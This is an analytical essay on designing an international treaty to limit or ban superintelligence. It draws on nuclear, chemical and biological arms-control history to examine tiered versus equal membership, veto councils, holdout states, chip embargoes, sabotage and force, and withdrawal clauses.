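| Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years | Ten projects | Two projects |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly risk stays at 2% per project | 87% | 33% |
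| The yearly risk halves each year | 33% | 8% |

Cutting ten projects to two helps a great deal in both cases. But if the risk doesn't fall, the club itself still has a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that nonproliferation would not be enough in that case, and that governments would need either verified limits on everyone or a single international project.

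Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead was worth little, and they could agree to have fewer. A slightly better AI, by contrast, may remain worth the risk to whoever builds it. In that case, the leading states would have to restrain both themselves and everyone else.

Self-restraint is also the hardest thing to get. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers agreeing to stop developing a powerful military technology when they had no substitute for it. They also worry about inspections, because digital weapons depend on secrecy. A state can show inspectors its missiles and still use them, but it may lose the use of any cyber weapons it reveals.

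### Three treaties that treat states equally

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits every member from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The major powers accepted this fairly easily because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues explain, biological weapons could harm the side that used them and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts thought that germ weapons would add a "negligible" amount to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. It shows that great powers will accept an equal ban on something they can do without, but that applying the ban equally did not make them comply.

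The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a more encouraging precedent. It prohibits chemical weapons for all members equally and lets an international organization inspect any member. Members declared 97 production facilities, and Scher and colleagues report that most have been verifiably destroyed. The two largest possessors, Russia and the United States, also destroyed their declared stockpiles under inspection, though Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the original deadline.

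But powerful states kept some advantages in practice. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Inspections also haven't guaranteed compliance. Wasil and colleagues describe how Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors. The other members responded only by suspending some of its rights and privileges. The United States and Russia still had nuclear weapons, so the convention doesn't show whether they would give up something they couldn't replace.

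The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids every party to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, describes diplomats celebrating when 122 states adopted it on 7 July 2017. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies had boycotted the talks. The treaty entered into force in 2021, and Egel (2025), in *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, counts it among the high points of five decades of disarmament efforts. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

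A superintelligence ban signed only by states without frontier developers would have the same weakness. In September 2026, 22 governments led by Finland and Norway jointly declared that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The next day, President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

These countries have some leverage that the opponents of nuclear weapons lacked, because AI companies want customers in places like Austria and Ireland, which were never a market for warheads. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every government to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. A group of large markets could therefore put pressure on American developers even if the United States did not sign. But if the group excluded those developers, it would lose access to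 the best models, and its own businesses would complain.

### Equal in waiting

In a study of how states without nuclear weapons have fared under the NPT, Egeland argues that the treaty produced three classes of states instead of two. The five nuclear-weapon states were at the top. Their allies came next, because they could rely on American or Soviet weapons, help plan for their use, and sometimes host them. The non-aligned states, many of them former colonies, had no nuclear protection.

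An AI treaty could easily reproduce the middle level. If governments adopted all the institutions Belfield proposes, an American-led group would train the frontier models, and its allies would have shares in the project. Other compliant states could buy chips but would have no share. An ally such as Japan might resent its rank much less than Indonesia would, and Washington could point to the allies' consent as evidence that the treaty was fair.

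In the 1960s the non-aligned states objected to being ranked lowest. In February 1966 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told senators he was surprised that these states cared more about disarmament by the nuclear powers than about guarantees of protection. Romania wanted the treaty to end the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear countries. Ghana's delegate complained that the superpowers had treated other states "as if they counted for little". Chile's delegate said that developing countries wanted to be "subjects and not objects of history". Brazil's delegate had warned in 1963 against treating countries without the bomb as spectators.

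In Egeland's account, the disarmament article and the treaty's original 25-year term allowed these governments to call themselves "equal in waiting", inferior for a while but on the way to equality. Every year without disarmament made that description less believable. He identifies three crises of legitimacy (1975 to 1978, 1991 to 1999, and 2013 to 2017), each of which led to a burst of new conferences and institutions. The new forums gave the aggrieved states a voice and made the system acceptable again, which helped the inequality last. He also finds that multilateral negotiations have never directly led to the dismantling of a warhead.

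A tiered AI treaty could easily repeat this. Annual reviews and advisory panels might keep excluded states talking for decades without moving any of them up a class. A government that only wants stability would consider this a success, but one that joined on the promise of eventual equality would have reason to distrust every new forum.

The 2017 treaty broke with this pattern by abolishing the two classes in law, though only among states that were already in the non-nuclear class. Egeland calls it a symbolic response to the nuclear powers' failure to keep their NPT commitments. Symbols matter to governments that want other states to recognize them as equals, but a symbolic AI treaty would not prevent anyone from training a model.

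Some historians doubt that the NPT was ever a bargain of this kind. Roland Popp, whose work Egeland discusses, argues that the two superpowers drove the negotiations for their own Cold War purposes and that the "grand bargain" is a later idealization. Egeland agrees that the superpowers were in charge, but shows that the demand for disarmament influenced the treaty's wording. If Popp is right, most states joined for reasons that had little to do with equality, and hierarchy is less of a threat to an AI treaty than Egeland's history suggests.

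Supporters of having two classes of states often defend the division as a practical compromise between anarchy and disarmament. In *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, Egeland (2021) treats that defense as a political ideology. His criticism is useful because arrangements called practical are usually practical for the states already at the top. Still, it doesn't show that an equal alternative was available in 1968.

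Emery-Xu and colleagues concede most of the hierarchy objection for AI. They expect NPT+ to divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and think this is probably unavoidable if only some nations control the most advanced systems. They would soften the division by guaranteeing everyone else access to the economic benefits, and cite research suggesting that such guarantees could persuade weaker states to leave the race. They add that the high cost of AI has already left small countries dependent on large ones. This is true, but a country can hope to escape a dependence that comes from the market, and a treaty would make it illegal to try.

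### What governments outside the leading group want

India never joined the NPT, and it objected to the treaty's double standard. In 1998, after India's nuclear tests, the government adviser Jaswant Singh asked in his Foreign Affairs essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid" why deterrence should work for Western countries, which insisted on keeping their weapons, but not for India. An Indian official could raise the same objection about AI, since it is hard to explain why frontier models would be safe enough for American companies to train but not for Indian companies.

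Indian leaders have talked about AI mostly in terms of access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where countries are short of computing power, skilled people, data and money.

China makes the argument from equality most directly. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. These objections apply to almost everything in the Secure Chips Agreement.

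Beijing might not hold to this position if it were offered a place in the top class. Egeland notes that China and France both strongly opposed a nonproliferation treaty before they had nuclear weapons. Both later joined the NPT as privileged members.

African governments have fewer chips and less bargaining power. In a declaration adopted in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund to build computing infrastructure, support African AI companies and train people. A treaty that only applied the same prohibition to every state would provide very little of the help they sought to take part in AI development.

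The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money to buy chips and have sought them through separate deals with Washington. Such deals may weaken united opposition to a tiered system, because the richest excluded states can buy a better position for themselves, much as America's allies did under the NPT, and leave the poorer ones to object.

None of these governments needs superintelligence to get what it is asking for, so a universal ban would conflict with their demands much less than a chip embargo would, provided the treaty also gave them real access to permitted AI. But a ban that only held every state at its current level would preserve the present distribution of chips, and many of these governments would see that as still a hierarchy.

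### A council of two

The MIRI agreement applies the same prohibition to every party, but only the United States and China would start with a seat and a veto on its Executive Council. The council would appoint the head of the technical body and set the budget. A company in France or India would need both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a medium-sized training run.

Scher and colleagues give three main reasons. No agreement could work without these two countries, and each will join only if the terms suit its interests. A small council can change the rules faster as the technology changes. Two rivals that distrust each other can each check compliance themselves instead of relying on an international agency. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, and would let it invite other parties to its discussions.

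The first reason explains why the two would need seats, but not why nobody else should have one. Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates the NPT's "Board of Governors", meaning the IAEA's board. But the MIRI council would have no elected members, while elected members hold most of the seats on the IAEA's board and all 41 on the Chemical Weapons Convention's council.

A closer precedent is the commission that oversees the START treaties, in which American and Russian officials decide by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that it settled the disputes that arose under START I. But a two-member body cannot outvote a member that stops attending. When the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START in January 2023, Russia had not met for a session since October 2021.

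Deadlock would do more damage in AI because the limits have to be tightened as training becomes more efficient. Even an emergency change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. If one member blocked all tightening for two years while training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could do what had previously taken 9 × 10^24. The two vetoes would therefore do the most harm when the limits need updating, which is the task for which Scher and colleagues want a small council.

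The vetoes would give other countries some protection, because neither Washington nor Beijing could loosen the rules alone. The greater danger to those countries is that the two might agree to loosen them. The technical body may authorize training above the limit for activities that its director considers safe, and the council appoints the director and can dismiss him. The article on training doesn't require the body to offer the same exceptions to every party. The two governments could therefore get quite far in allowing themselves larger models without formally amending the treaty.

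The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better rule for inspections than the MIRI agreement. Under the convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council oppose it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Scher and colleagues model the MIRI agreement's challenge inspections on the convention's, but an inspection under their agreement goes ahead only if every council member approves. The United States and China both accepted the convention's rule when they joined in 1997, so there is precedent for asking them to accept it. However, the rule is largely untested, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

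The same idea could apply to training limits. A simple majority of a larger council could tighten them, while loosening them would require the consent of both leading powers and most of the other members. Each leading power would keep its protection against a rival's breakout but could no longer block new restrictions. It seems unlikely that either would sign on those terms. Scher and colleagues may well be right that the two countries would join the treaty only if each had a veto.

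### One ban with graded rights below it

The arguments for dividing states into tiers are strongest when the concern is misuse, while loss of control is the best reason to treat all states equally. A treaty could therefore ban superintelligence for everyone and give countries different rights to train and use less powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that any eventual regime may combine elements of several models.

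If an AI treaty sorted states into classes, a state's class would have to depend on something it can change. The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so Brazil could not join them however well it behaved. Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries according to how well they regulate AI, and a country could gain or lose its certificate.

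Suppose the parties ban superintelligence and all general-purpose training above 10^24 FLOP. Below that limit, a certified country can license its own companies' runs. A country without a certificate can use hosted models and supervised computing time, but an international inspector must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. Indonesia starts without a certificate, hires and trains regulators, passes an audit in the third year, and then licenses its own companies' runs.

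Suppose the American regulator fails the same audit. American companies would officially need an international inspector's approval until the regulator improved, but the United States could ignore the finding. The obvious penalty is to withhold chips. Indonesia would lose its chip imports for the same failure, but this penalty would not work against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Although the Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making them, both depend on American protection.

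Equal criteria would still be useful. A published finding against the American regulator would give other governments, investors and American courts grounds to act, whereas a two-class treaty would not subject that regulator to an audit. States would also need to be able to afford to meet the criteria. A poor country with few engineers may regulate AI badly through no fault of its own, and if rich countries don't pay to train its inspectors, certification will depend mostly on a state's wealth.

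The harder disagreement would be over the ban itself. Governments that doubt superintelligence is dangerous would see the ban as giving something up for nothing, and the graded rights beneath it would not change their minds. They might still accept common audits and conditions on chip sales, which would amount to a tiered treaty without the universal ban. Such a treaty would reduce the number of dangerous projects but leave the states most able to build a superintelligence free to continue.

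## Whether the treaty could survive states that stay outside

A government that dislikes the terms of an AI treaty can refuse to join, or join and leave later. The NPT has survived both, but a ban on superintelligence might not, because its supporters think a single project that built superintelligence outside the treaty could kill everyone, including people in member states.

### How the nuclear regime lived with its holdouts

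Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, the year before the NPT opened for signature. India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974, and the CIA soon listed ten more countries that might follow. As Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired the bomb since, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads.

Governments responded to India's test mainly by making it harder for other states to build a bomb. Exporters drew up a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. NPT membership grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975.

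The holdouts themselves faced fairly light penalties. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after both tested weapons in 1998, then lifted most of them within about three years. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India kept its weapons but agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It gained much of the trade that Article IV of the NPT promises without accepting the ban in Article II. A large country considering an AI treaty might also expect better terms if it waited.

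North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, then suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the 1993 notice, claimed that only one day of the notice period remained, and left. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that many parties do not recognize the withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but the country kept its nuclear weapons.

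Iran stayed in the treaty and came under attack. Scher and colleagues list the measures against its nuclear program, which included UN sanctions and Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors, but it denies wanting a bomb and did not have one.

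A government could conclude from these cases that a state with a working bomb is safer than a state suspected of trying to build one.

The NPT nevertheless survived, partly because most of its members had little use for nuclear weapons and many had a powerful ally. A new arsenal frightened the neighbors, but they could deter its owner as the older nuclear powers deterred each other. No state had to use a bomb just because another had built one, so governments had years to respond to each failure.

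### One more arsenal or one irreversible event

Scher and colleagues write in a footnote to the MIRI agreement that a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same footnote. They compare building a superintelligence to a nuclear war rather than to building a nuclear arsenal. On their view, other states could not then deter the owner, because the owner would not control the superintelligence.

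If a single superintelligence could cause human extinction, the NPT's record is much worse than it looks. Only four nuclear-armed states, about 2% of the world's countries, are outside the treaty, which is an impressive result for nonproliferation. But if four states each built a superintelligence, each one could cause extinction. Even if each of five states outside an AI treaty had only an independent 5% chance of building a superintelligence during the halt, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 23%.

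A treaty against misuse could more easily tolerate states that stayed outside, as long as they kept their models to themselves. If one of them trained a model that was good at hacking, other countries could improve their defenses and threaten to retaliate, much as they do with nuclear weapons. But if it published the weights, anyone could get them the same day, so the treaty's members would have to put much more pressure on that state.

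Governments that disagree about the danger of AI will also disagree about states that stay outside the treaty. A government that expects superintelligence to be fatal will see a country that trains larger models than the treaty allows as a threat to everyone's life, even though that country may believe it is building a better translation service.

### Carrots, and who pays for them

MIRI's technical governance team has published a reply to the objection that some countries will never sign. It wants to bring most outsiders in by making membership worth having. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The United States and China would pay for most of the early monitoring, when there would be few members and many outsiders to watch.

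MIRI recognizes that even a harmless holdout would cause trouble. Members would have to spend money watching it. Another government could secretly move its research there, and companies free of safety rules could undercut those that had to follow them. Companies in countries still deciding would then lobby against joining.

Import bans are meant to keep companies from escaping the rules by operating from countries outside the agreement. Members would refuse AI services from those countries, so the companies could not sell to American or Chinese customers. The ban would work best against a small exporting country. A large country's companies could sell to its own population and might be glad to lose their foreign competitors.

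MIRI wants participation at least as wide as the NPT's. That would still leave several states outside, and those states could be the ones with chips. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips join. It expects most of them to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

### Denying chips

States outside the MIRI agreement would find it hard to buy any modern electronics. By default, members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues don't say how often the coalition would grant permission. If it rarely did, the agreement would amount to an embargo on much of an outside country's economy, and that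 country's government might see this as a hostile act even if no one had mentioned force.

The rule on AI chips is a presumption rather than an absolute ban, so the coalition could make an exception like the one India received in 2008. Exceptions would help keep peace with large states outside the treaty, but each one would give states less reason to join.

Taiwan would need special treatment from the start. It makes most of the world's AI chips but is not in the United Nations, and China would object to its signing as a state. Read strictly, the draft would deny Taiwan chipmaking equipment, even though Taiwan uses the most. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

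MIRI also expects outsiders' chips to wear out or become obsolete. Wear would limit them, but obsolescence would matter less than it does today, because members would restrict research into better AI chips and old chips would stay competitive for longer. Better training methods would also let an outsider do more with the chips it had. If training efficiency tripled every year, two-thirds of its chips would have to fail annually to keep its effective capacity from growing. If research restrictions cut the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, a third would have to fail.

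### What 16 chips can do

The 16 H100s that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored would need about five years to reach the agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP if they ran at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Under MIRI's more optimistic assumptions about their speed, they would need two years.

Both figures are for the treaty's first day. The table shows how long the same 16 chips would later take to match that run if efficiency kept tripling every year.

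| Years after the treaty starts | FLOP needed to match the original 10^24 run | Time at 40% of 16-bit speed | Time on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days | 3 days |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at around a million dollars, which is too little to deter a state. It also acknowledges that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, though a run lasting two years might attract attention.

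Matching a 10^24 run would not give a holdout a superintelligence. When MIRI chose the limit, it did not consider even the much larger frontier models then available dangerous in the relevant sense. What a holdout could do with 16 chips is therefore a better indication of how long the treaty's limits would remain meaningful than of how soon a holdout could end the world.

A state outside the treaty would also have no reason to stop at 16 chips. The Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain may each buy 35,000 Blackwell chips. Even counting each chip as only one H100, which understates its power, 35,000 of them could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 83 days. If either country refused to join, an embargo would come too late to prevent that run.

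MIRI accepts that research outside the treaty could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks a state with little compute would need many years to do this. That seems plausible if progress is steady, since testing new methods usually takes a lot of computation. It seems less plausible for a single large discovery, which a few people with modest hardware might make.

### Stopping people from helping

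Members would therefore also try to keep expertise away from holdouts. Their research restrictions would apply to their companies and citizens anywhere in the world. MIRI wants researchers to know they risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement, and would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from traveling to such countries.

Few people may be able to lead the development of a frontier model. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to build one. Governments could watch that many people, but a state outside the treaty would need to recruit only a few of them.

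Paying researchers to stay would probably cause less resentment than threatening them. In 1994 several governments founded the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. MIRI's proposal would similarly fund safer jobs for former frontier AI developers. This would cost much less than a war, but it would still be expensive, because AI companies pay their best researchers far more than any Soviet institute paid its physicists.

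### Watching a state that admits no inspectors

A state outside the MIRI agreement could refuse a challenge inspection. The coalition would have to rely on satellites, spies, intercepted communications and defectors, and would offer asylum to anyone who exposed a forbidden project. The draft encourages members to share intelligence about outsiders but does not require it, because governments want to protect their sources.

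These sources reveal large data centers much better than they reveal small ones or what the chips inside are doing. The coalition would therefore know least about the countries it might consider using force against.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Under Article XII of the MIRI agreement, any single member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy data centers by military force.

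Under the draft, such actions must be necessary and proportionate, and attackers must minimize harm to civilians where practical. They may not use an attack to change a government or take territory. They must publicly identify the target, explain the purpose and say when they will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

Scher and colleagues have a fair reason for proposing an explicit rule on attacks. States already attack programs they fear, whatever treaties permit. A rule might restrain them, and it would warn potential holdouts what to expect. But the Executive Council would review an attack only after it happened, and the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

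The threat of force might also persuade a country to hide its work. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack led Saddam Hussein to put far more effort into the secret program that inspectors found ten years later. A holdout could respond to threats by moving its chips from one visible data center to many small sites. It would then train large models more slowly but be harder to stop.

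Force is also least useful against a state that can retaliate. Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and both Israel and the United States have bombed Iran, but none of the countries they bombed had nuclear weapons. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since its first nuclear test. MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that pursue dangerous technology, but North Korea obtained its weapons despite severe sanctions, and years of sabotage delayed Iran's program without ending it. If a training run succeeded in producing a superintelligence, there might be no time for a second attempt at sabotage.

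### Mistaken attacks and escalation

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose the coalition watches 200 suspicious data centers in states outside the treaty, and two of them are training forbidden models. If its analysts flag 90% of the data centers training forbidden models and 5% of the others, they will raise about 12 alarms, about 10 of them false.

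The analysts could investigate further before anyone attacked, but Scher and colleagues expect AI to develop so quickly that members may have to act within days. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had, even though it had months to examine the evidence and UN inspectors had been working in the country.

An attack on a data center would probably kill fewer people than an invasion, but attacking a harmless one by mistake could still start a war. The country attacked would know that the data center had been running a hospital service or a weather model, and would see a group of richer countries destroying its technology. A powerful ally, if it had one, might join the fight. If the country really was training a dangerous model, a failed attack might persuade it to hurry.

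MIRI's own researchers have warned about this kind of instability in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which compares four possible futures. In one, countries restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war as high, list escalation among its drawbacks, and worry that it stays stable only while each side can see what the other is doing. They rate the risk of war as low in their preferred future, an internationally coordinated halt.

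These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, and the low rating makes most sense among states that admit each other's inspectors. The coalition and a holdout would rely on spying and threats instead of inspections, so their relationship would look much more like the future that Barnett and Scher consider dangerous. A halt might still be fairly peaceful with one or two weak holdouts, but probably not with a large, nuclear-armed one.

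The treaty could also collapse before anyone built a superintelligence. MIRI expects that if members doubted they could stop a project outside the treaty, some might leave and join the race. India's 1974 nuclear test did not drive members out of the NPT in this way, but far more governments want capable AI than ever wanted nuclear weapons.

### Force against a state that never agreed

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a holdout that trained a model above 10^24 FLOP would break no rule it had agreed to. Members could promise not to treat each other's attacks on data centers as aggression, but they could not make that promise for a holdout under attack.

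The UN Charter binds nearly every state. It forbids them to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorizes it or they are exercising the right to self-defense, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues appeal to Article 51, arguing that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act first.

That argument is difficult to make under existing law. Governments disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack begins, but those that allow it usually require the attack to be imminent. A company training a model is not attacking anyone, and its government may have no hostile intentions. If Scher and colleagues are right, the danger is an accident that would kill everyone, including the builders. Lawyers have very little precedent for treating a possible future accident as an armed attack.

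The closest precedent weighs against justifying an attack on a state outside the treaty as self-defense. When Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, it claimed to be defending itself against a future nuclear weapon, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Israel and the United States also claimed self-defense when they bombed Iran in 2025, and many governments rejected the claim.

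The Security Council offers a better legal route, because its binding decisions apply to all UN members whether or not they have signed a treaty. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. The Council could also declare superintelligence a threat to peace, impose limits on training and authorize force against violators. Russia, Britain and France could each veto such a decision, so the United States and China would need all three to support it or abstain.

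A government convinced that it faced extinction would probably attack without legal authority. But other states are more likely to tolerate an attack that the Council has approved, and less likely to suspect that Washington and Beijing are simply protecting their lead.

### Becoming a holdout by leaving

A party can become a holdout by withdrawing, and it may keep the chips it acquired as a member. The NPT requires three months' notice, following a formula from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The formula lets a state withdraw to protect its supreme interests, but gives the other parties and the Security Council some time to dissuade it or prepare. North Korea made that time almost useless by counting days from a notice it had suspended ten years earlier.

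The MIRI agreement requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, because it would first have to send all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently inoperable, under the watch of inspectors. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a former member from starting a forbidden training run, so that nobody has a reason to attack it. The state would still be subject to Protective Actions after it left.

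This rule formally closes the NPT's gap, but a government that wanted to race would have little reason to obey it and could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The rule would be hardest on a state that left for an innocent reason, such as a trade dispute, because that state would lose the hardware that ran its hospitals and banks. Some governments might refuse to join a treaty with such a heavy penalty for leaving.

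Finke proposes four months' notice, for nearly the opposite reason. The notice period would protect a member that wanted to leave because an outsider was catching up. Finke imagines a holdout that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so members who gave notice when work began would be free to train larger models by the time it was finished. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

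Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. The clause depends on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could, four months would no longer be the natural period. That period would also need to change if companies learned to build data centers faster.

States might be able to leave even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. Under the law of treaties, a state can sometimes withdraw after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a holdout with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as such a change. Mentioning holdouts in the treaty would weaken that argument, because it would show that the drafters had foreseen them.

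Finke and MIRI disagree about what a member should do when an outsider gets close. Finke would let the member leave the treaty and stay ahead. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think staying ahead in a race to superintelligence protects nobody, so they would have members stop the outsider instead. Finke's answer suits a government that mainly fears a rival with better AI, but it doesn't help one that fears losing control of its own AI.

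Neither set of terms would do much to keep the United States or China from leaving. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal under the MIRI agreement, it would have to surrender or disable most of the AI hardware on its territory while Chinese inspectors watched, but no coalition could force it to do so. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations if they had no technical means of shutting down each other's chips. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defenses the treaty prohibited, and Russia could do little except object.
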